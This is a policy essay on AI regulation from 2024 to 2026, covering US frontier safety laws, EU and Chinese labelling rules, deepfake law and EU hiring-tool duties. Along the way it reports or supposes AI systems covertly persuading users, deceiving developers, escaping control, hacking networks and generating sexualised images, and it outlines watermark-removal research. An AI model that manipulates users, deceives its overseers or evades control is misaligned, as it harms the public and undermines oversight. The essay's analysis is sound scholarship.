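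Suppose someone asks a model to help break into a power company's network. The attacker could most easily prevent the harm, by not attacking, but may be anonymous or live abroad, so enforcement has to begin with someone the law can reach. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse requests, review suspicious accounts and close them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such review much easier than making the model itself safe, because an account may contain hundreds of requests that reveal what its owner is doing.

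Any restriction will still be fairly imprecise, because the power company's own engineers need to look for the same weaknesses to repair them. Curl and Rozenshtein prefer to strengthen defences where possible, for example by using AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do. If the attacker has downloaded an open model and removed its safeguards, no company sees the requests. The developer's tests before release then matter a great deal, because the developer cannot take the weights back.

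The phishing example fits the models of 2024 better than those of 2026. A model that writes one email has little information about the attack, while an agent that scans a network, takes over an account and copies files has access to most of it. Even so, the agent may lack information about whether the network's owner has agreed to a test. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws is also out of date.

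By these criteria, lawmakers should address biased hiring mainly through rules on use. To address cyberattacks, they need to impose duties on developers and on the companies that run models, alongside better defences.

### Management-based regulation

After deciding whom to regulate, lawmakers must decide what to require. In 2003 the law professor Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer compared three kinds of rule. The first specifies the equipment or method companies must use. The second sets a result, such as a maximum level of pollution. The third, management-based regulation, requires each company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and carry it out. American meat processors, for example, must identify the points where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and keep records.

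Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries in which companies differ too much for one method to work and regulators cannot easily measure the result. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Developers train and protect their models in different ways, and nobody has a reliable measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum add that AI has too many uses for fixed barriers to work. They prefer regulation that works like a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner stays alert.

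A company may write an impressive plan and then ignore it, or write one that requires very little. Some evidence suggests that planning rules can work anyway. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories released less toxic waste in American states that required them to plan reductions, although the effect faded after about six years. But factories often save money by wasting fewer chemicals, while an AI developer that delays a release for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival. Regulators would therefore probably need to supervise AI developers more closely to get the same result.

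### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois adopted a form of management-based regulation. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 relies on transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, following the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, the group Newsom had convened. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026). Lawmakers there estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market.

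Coverage under the laws depends on both the model and the company. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a mixed test of this kind as a sensible intermediate step. The drawback of using revenue is that a start-up that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on a powerful model but had few customers would escape the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would include it.

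The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that California uses the same definition, and the Illinois bill copies it. The definition does not cover the biased hiring tool. It also does not cover help for a hacker who directs each step of an attack, however much damage follows.

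A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, protects its model weights and manages its internal use of models. It must follow the framework and review it every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details if they explain in general terms what they removed.

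| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
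| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York goes further than California in setting up a permanent supervisor, a new office in its financial services department that can write rules. Large developers must register with the office and share its costs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, checked in November 2026, still listed 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Congress could preempt all three laws.

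The main addition in Illinois is the audit, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also mentions stronger rules on internal whistleblowing and a ban on local AI regulation. Latham & Watkins confirm that the audit duty begins in 2028. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the bill became law, the auditor could have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and check whether the developer had complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

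These laws are a compromise because they regulate development without imposing SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its power to sue over a catastrophe. A state can penalise a large developer for failing to publish or report required information, making a false statement or breaking its own framework. The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of 3% or more. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the chance of being caught deters companies more than the size of the fine, so the Illinois audit may matter more than the state's $3 million maximum.

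### Early compliance

Only California's law, SB 53, had taken effect by December 2026, so there is little evidence yet. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Outsiders could make the complaint because OpenAI had published both its framework and its account of the release. But a developer that writes its own rules can write them vaguely and then argue for the interpretation that suits it.

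A developer can also change the promises in its framework. Suppose it has promised to let outside experts test any model with advanced hacking skills before release. Skipping the test would break the law, but if the developer first removes the promise, it only has to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. An auditor in Illinois should notice a skipped test but would have no grounds to object to the removal.

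Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants federal law to close this gap. In a separate article, ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own commitments over the previous two years. Much of that period came before SB 53 took effect, so this record is not a fair test of the law, but it does suggest that developers will use the freedom to revise their frameworks.

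Under the New York and Illinois definitions, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model's deception of its developer counts even without injury if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report an agent that broke into another company's network and copied its files without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer.

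European law has not fully solved the problem of unreported AI incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The company has also not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may partly explain this.

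## Rules for the information environment, 2024–2026

The American frontier laws deal with single catastrophic incidents, but harm to the information environment rarely takes that form. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a voter that a candidate opposes raising pensions. The answer breaks no law in most countries, and one voter's mistake is unlikely to matter. If the chatbot gives the same answer to two million people before a close election, it may change the result, but no single voter has lost anything a court could compensate.

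Lawful outputs can also weaken the news outlets that might correct such a mistake. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 American adults' browsing in March 2025. Participants clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. But a publisher that loses many of its search readers can afford fewer reporters, including those whose work the summaries draw on.

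As fakes become common, people can also dismiss real photographs and recordings as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd in a photograph of one of its rallies. In 2018 the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had named the advantage liars gain in this way the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested it in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Dismissing a true scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support if people had read about the scandal, but not if they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so video may be less persuasive evidence now.

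### What companies tell their investors

Companies have little financial reason to look for harms that nobody can sue over. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important.

Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, then used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event and could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk. Companies had disclosed the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of "social system harms", a category that covers disinformation, damage to the information ecosystem and concentration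 of power. They had not disclosed it for any of the 65 incidents of damage to the information ecosystem.

Two of the incidents, both in November 2024, involved Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings covered the first type of risk but not the second. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that whether companies disclose a harm depends on whether it is likely to cost them money. Someone who suffers discrimination or a privacy breach can complain or sue, but harm to the public rarely gives any individual a claim.

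The study cannot show whether the undisclosed harms cost the companies anything. It also leaves out OpenAI, TikTok and X, which did not file these reports. However, it counted even a general sentence about a type of risk as disclosure, which favors the companies.

Allmendinger and colleagues propose that public authorities make such harms expensive, for instance through fines. The threat of fines alone does not seem to have been enough. Since August 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has allowed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the largest platforms, yet company filings left out 67 of the 70 social system harms from 2024 onwards. Some of those incidents may have involved companies or countries the Act does not cover.

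### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

The danger to voters depends partly on how easily a chatbot can change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

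The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI's lead was 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to a person's message length and writing speed.

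The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when the AI was making things up. Voters' scepticism may therefore be a weak defence against a fluent chatbot that gets its facts wrong.

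In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. But the AI's effect on opinion in the policy experiments had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months.

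These people had agreed to discuss a chosen topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied what happens when a company secretly instructs an everyday assistant to argue for a position. There was some precedent for this in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

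Velez and colleagues built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided the voters into three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each member's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

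Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just distinguishable from zero but a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Rarity isn't the full explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a long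 conversation full of facts.

If a shift of 1 point carried over to an election, which is a large assumption, it would amount to 100,000 votes among ten million voters, enough to decide a close race. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. But they gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might achieve more. The company would also run a greater risk of discovery, since users in the study rated even this restrained covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

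Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers. Independent auditors could therefore ask the same questions regularly and look for changes in the answers, without access to the model's weights or instructions.

### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks. This duty can address harm that builds up from many lawful posts or answers, because the Commission does not have to prove that any particular post was illegal. Platforms and search engines must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before adding a feature likely to have a critical effect on risk. They must consider elections and public debate, and give approved researchers access to data.

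A search provider that finds its AI answers give the right polling date in German but the wrong one in Romanian could correct its sources, send voters to the election authority or stop answering questions about elections. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) tested such refusals in Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, using ten languages and the European and American elections of 2024, and found major inconsistencies between languages. Refusals also block accurate answers along with wrong ones.

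The Act's moderation rules still fit chatbots badly because, as Stanusch and colleagues note, the rules deal with material that users provide. The Commission did not adopt Hacker and colleagues' proposal to extend those rules to all large language models. In April 2024 it instead issued narrower guidelines on elections for very large services, which treated both the creation and the spread of AI content as sources of risk. A chatbot with too few users to count as very large has none of these duties unless it is part of a larger service.

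It is also difficult to decide when a company has done enough about a risk that it measures itself. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for more concrete failures. X had sold blue check marks that misled users about who was verified, kept an inadequate database of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data.

### Marking and labelling in the EU

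The AI Act addresses the problem with rules about disclosing the origin of content. Under Article 50, chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious. This rule would not have exposed the covert chatbot in the basic income experiment, because its users already knew it was AI. Other parts of the article cover content that spreads beyond the chatbot, and they divide the duties between those who supply a generator and those who use it.

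Suppose a campaign consultancy uses an AI video generator to make a clip in which a mayor appears to admit taking a bribe. The generator's supplier must put a machine-readable mark in the file and provide a way to detect it. As the deployer, the consultancy cannot rely on that hidden mark and must also label the clip visibly by the time anyone first sees it. If the clip were obvious satire, the consultancy could use a more discreet disclosure that did not spoil the joke.

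The rule for text is narrower. A deployer must label AI text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a competent person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that checking the grammar is not enough. A newspaper can publish an AI summary without a label if an editor has checked its substance and takes responsibility for it.

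The guidelines also show how much the labelling duty leaves out. If an unpaid supporter of the mayor's rival makes the same clip at home and posts it on social media, the supporter is not a deployer under the AI Act and has no duty to label it, however many people watch it. A platform that only distributes the clip is not a deployer either. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and a very large platform may have to act under the Digital Services Act.

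The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems, and Article 50 directly covers only systems. A developer that releases only the weights of a video model has no duty to mark what other people make with it. Anyone who builds a public video generator on that model must mark its output, even if the generator is free and open source. However, it may be easier to build a mark into the model than to rely on every firm that uses the model to add one.

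The duties began on 2 August 2026, though generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. The maximum fines are the same as for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission approved their text on 20 July but stated in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

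A voluntary code of practice, published in June, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to store digitally signed metadata about the content's origin in the file and to add an invisible watermark to the content itself. They also agree to keep existing marks where they can and offer free detection. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

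The law requires marks to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as technically feasible. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, notes that no existing method meets all four requirements. A fact-checker who finds a suspicious image may have to try each company's detector in turn. Under the code, companies have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. Meta has warned that a growing variety of labels could end up "overwhelming people", PPC Land reports.

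### China and California

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, also place duties on platforms and private users. A company that generates realistic content has to add a label that people can see or hear, and embed metadata identifying the service and the item. Anyone who posts AI content must declare it. The platform then checks the file and labels the post as AI-generated if it finds the metadata, possibly AI-generated if it finds none but the user has declared the content, or suspected AI-generated if it only detects signs of AI.

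A user can ask for a copy without a visible label, but the company must explain the user's duties and keep a record for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. These rules would cover the supporter who made the clip of the mayor at home. But in a country that censors political speech and requires people to register their real names, the company's records could also help officials find whoever made a satirical video.

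California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. Lawmakers passed it in 2024, then moved its start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From 2027, large platforms must let users see a file's provenance data, the record of where it came from. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer a way to mark genuine recordings. This could help with the liar's dividend, because someone with a true recording could show where it came from.

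The fake clip of the mayor would be treated differently under each set of rules.

| Rules | Company that supplies the generator | Person who makes and posts the clip | Platform that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Marks the file and makes detection available | Labels it, unless acting privately | No duty |
| EU Digital Services Act | No duty, unless the generator is part of a very large service | No duty to label | Assesses and reduces risks, if very large |
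| China's labelling rules | Adds a visible label and metadata | Declares and labels it | Checks the file and labels the post |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Adds a hidden disclosure, offers a visible one and a detector | No duty | From 2027, shows provenance data that it finds |

### Whether marks survive and labels work

All these marking rules work only if the marks last until someone sees the content. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with signed provenance data to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. That same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that platforms had labelled about 30% of its 516 test posts. Both tests came before the duties in the EU and California began, so they show how platforms behaved when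 labelling was mostly voluntary.

Metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a platform compresses a file. Watermarks are harder to lose by accident, but a deliberate attacker can often remove them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added random noise to marked images and then reconstructed them with another model. This removed 93–99% of the marks left by one particularly resilient method, while simpler attacks removed no more than 3%. They suggest that a watermark which changes the image's visible content might last longer. Marking may therefore work best for the large amount of AI content whose makers aren't trying to hide its origin.

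Even a label that survives may not have the effect lawmakers want. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy. Some were told that AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Most people believed the label they saw, but it made no significant difference to how much they changed their minds. This is reasonable if the argument is sound, since its soundness does not depend on who or what wrote it.

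Labels affect whether people believe factual claims, but not very precisely. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false.

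In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake. A label may do almost no good when an image is meant to humiliate someone.

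### Intimate images

Unlike most harms in this layer, sexual deepfakes injure an identifiable person. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child.

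Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worry that platforms will remove lawful material to be safe, since the act does not clearly penalise false requests. The victim also has to find the image before requesting its removal, and many people may have seen it by then.

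The Grok case showed the limits of removing images one at a time. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January 2026 the European Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act.

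At the time, the EU was already revising the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify some of its rules. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not ban such tools, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The member governments and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions the following March. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits a coalition of 57 members of the Parliament with the ban, which it calls a direct result of the Grok scandal. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, and the Parliament approved the whole package of revisions by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

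The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. Radel-Cormann (2026) explains in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that the ban applies to "nudifier" apps, which exist for this purpose, and can also apply to a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and correct misuse.

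A company therefore cannot escape the ban by declaring a harmless purpose, as it might have under the 2021 draft, but it does not automatically break the law whenever a determined user gets around its filters. Much will depend on what regulators consider reasonable. The Act also bans using a system to make such images, but it exempts private use, so national criminal law has to deal with someone who does this at home. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a missing label.

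### Election deepfakes and free speech

American lawmakers have had much less success with political deepfakes, despite rapid growth in AI advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026) reports a count by the journalism institute Poynter for the November midterms. The total was over 3,000 times as high as in 2024, and about 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose their use of AI, according to Fortune.

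These figures measure the use of AI, not deception. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage of farms or factories, while one advertisement showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. If a law required the same label on both, the label would do little to help voters identify which one was misleading.

California tried to target misleading election content. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Gavin Newsom said such a video should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws. AB 2839 let people sue over materially deceptive election content distributed with malice, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content after a complaint. Kohls sued, and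 X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the challenge.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The First Amendment protects much false speech, and a law that singles out speech for its content must usually be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling purpose. Mendez thought California had less restrictive options, including existing defamation law and speech that corrects the falsehood. The law exempted parodies that carried a disclaimer, but the disclaimer's text had to be as large as the largest other text in the video. Kohls showed that a disclaimer that size would have filled the whole screen.

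In August 2025 Mendez ruled against both laws. He held that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The Babylon Bee won another case in January 2026, when a federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's restrictions on deceptive election media.

These rulings still allow some rules on political deepfakes. A state can punish someone who tells voters the wrong polling date to keep them from voting, and a small, purely factual label on a paid advertisement would be easier to defend than a ban. But the objection is especially serious for collective harm. To prevent the combined harm of thousands of misleading messages, a government has to restrict messages that are each lawful on their own. Such restrictions also give officials, who may be candidates themselves, some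 power to decide which criticism is deceptive.

The Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem by regulating how companies manage risk while letting them choose their own measures. Critics reply that companies may remove lawful posts to avoid large fines. An American version would probably face the same constitutional challenge as California's laws.

### Platform, product or speaker

The 2024 laws targeted people who post deepfakes and platforms that host them. When a chatbot misinforms a voter directly, there may be no post and no other person involved, so the outcome depends on how the law classifies the chatbot.

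In the United States, Section 230 can shield a platform's operator from liability for information that someone else provides, but a chatbot composes its own answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that such output would probably not be protected. The law is less clear when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word. In the EU, the Commission's designation of ChatGPT's search function treats that part of the service much like a platform, because it connects people with information from elsewhere.

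If a chatbot is a product, a court can ask whether its design was unreasonably dangerous. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose companion chatbot a 14-year-old boy had used heavily before his suicide. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the question. State child safety laws also regulate features of companion chatbots. Product liability suits a physical injury better than a false belief about a pension policy, because courts have long been reluctant to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product.

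If the operator is treated as a speaker, it may gain constitutional protection but also become responsible for defamation. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false statement about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group, and treated the statement as the company's own. That year, however, an American court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. It did so partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

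A single chatbot can fit all three descriptions in one conversation if it finds a news article, summarises it wrongly and then encourages the user to keep talking. Lawmakers could regulate each activity separately, with provenance rules for what it retrieves, liability for false statements it makes about people, and safety standards for features that keep users engaged. None of these would give the voter in the pension example a remedy, because the false answer defamed nobody and caused no physical injury. A risk assessment could still have detected the error if someone had asked the chatbot the same question before the election.

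## Rules for AI in particular sectors, 2024–2026

A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool has a clearer legal complaint than a voter misinformed by a chatbot. The applicant has lost a chance at a job, and both the employer that chose the tool and the firm that built it are known. But the tool's most important component may come from another company.

Suppose a small software firm licenses a language model and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain buys it to fill shop jobs. Under the EU's AI Act, the tool is high-risk because its intended purpose is recruitment, which the Act lists as a sensitive use. The software firm is the tool's provider, the chain is its deployer, and the model's developer is a provider only of the model.

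### From the model to the employer

The software firm can't test its tool well if it knows nothing about the model. The AI Act therefore requires the developer to tell the firm what the model can and cannot do, how to build it into a product, and what kinds of data it was trained on. Developers that signed the Code of Practice have also promised to answer requests for more information, normally within 14 days. This information is fairly general, and it probably won't show whether the model rates women's CVs lower for warehouse jobs, because the developer may never have tested for that.

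In July 2026 the European Union published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Under the amended text, the firm and the developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A small firm may still have to accept whatever standard terms a large developer offers.

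The firm has to test the tool for bias, document how it works, and state its accuracy in the instructions. The final Act sets a more realistic standard for data than the 2021 draft, requiring data to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The firm can do most of the required work through its own tests, for instance by running thousands of past applications through the tool and comparing the results for different groups.

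Testing for racial bias is difficult because most CVs don't state the applicant's race, and data protection law restricts collecting this information. The Omnibus allows the firm to use data on race to find and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The firm must protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The supermarket chain may run similar checks under the same conditions, but this part of the law does not require it to.

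The chain's duties are simpler. It must follow the tool's instructions for use, assign trained staff who can overrule the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the tool played in the decision. Unlike most private employers, a public employer would also have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

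| Who | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Gives the software firm information about the model | August 2025 |
| Developer and software firm | Agree in writing on information, access and help | December 2027 |
| Software firm | Tests and documents the tool, and writes instructions | December 2027 |
| Supermarket chain | Oversees the tool, keeps logs and informs applicants | December 2027 |
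| Software firm and chain | Support their staff's understanding of AI | February 2025 |

The EU's AI Office supervises the model, while a national authority supervises the software firm and the chain. If the model's developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool.

### When a customer becomes the provider

As under the 2021 draft, a customer that gives a low-risk system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the supermarket chain adapted a rota-planning assistant to rank job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties, although it might know very little about how the assistant works. It would also take on those duties for the recruitment tool if it sold the tool under its own name or substantially modified it.

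The amended Act requires the assistant's original supplier to give the chain enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and provide access for testing. But the supplier has no such duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Suppliers have an obvious reason to include such a clause, so a chain that does turn the assistant into a high-risk system may get no help when it most needs it.

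However, a clause in the terms of service may not be enough to exempt a provider from high-risk duties. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. For example, a provider could not exclude recruitment in its terms while its other materials showed customers how to screen CVs.

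### The delay to the high-risk rules

Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The stated reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance, and some governments had been slow to set up national authorities. The duties on model providers did not depend on those standards or authorities, because the Code of Practice and the AI Office were already in place. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the Omnibus left those duties and the start of the AI Office's enforcement powers on their original schedule.

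The lack of standards is a good reason to postpone the technical requirements. Without standards, the software firm might pay for tests in 2026 and find a year later that regulators expected different ones. A large company can absorb that cost more easily than a small one. National authorities might also interpret the same requirement differently.

The argument is much weaker for the employer's duties. A supermarket chain doesn't need a technical standard to tell applicants that software will rank them, yet the Omnibus postponed that duty too. In the meantime, applicants have to rely on older laws, including discrimination and data protection law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and similar reasoning may apply to a ranking of job applicants.

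The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules after the rules take effect. If the firm lawfully sells one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. This gives companies a reason to release tools early and then avoid significant changes to their design. The exemption may matter less for tools built on language models, because developers regularly retire old models, and replacing one would probably count as a significant design change, which ends the exemption.

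Cuatrecasas explains that under the European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available. The Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

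### Regulators that already exist

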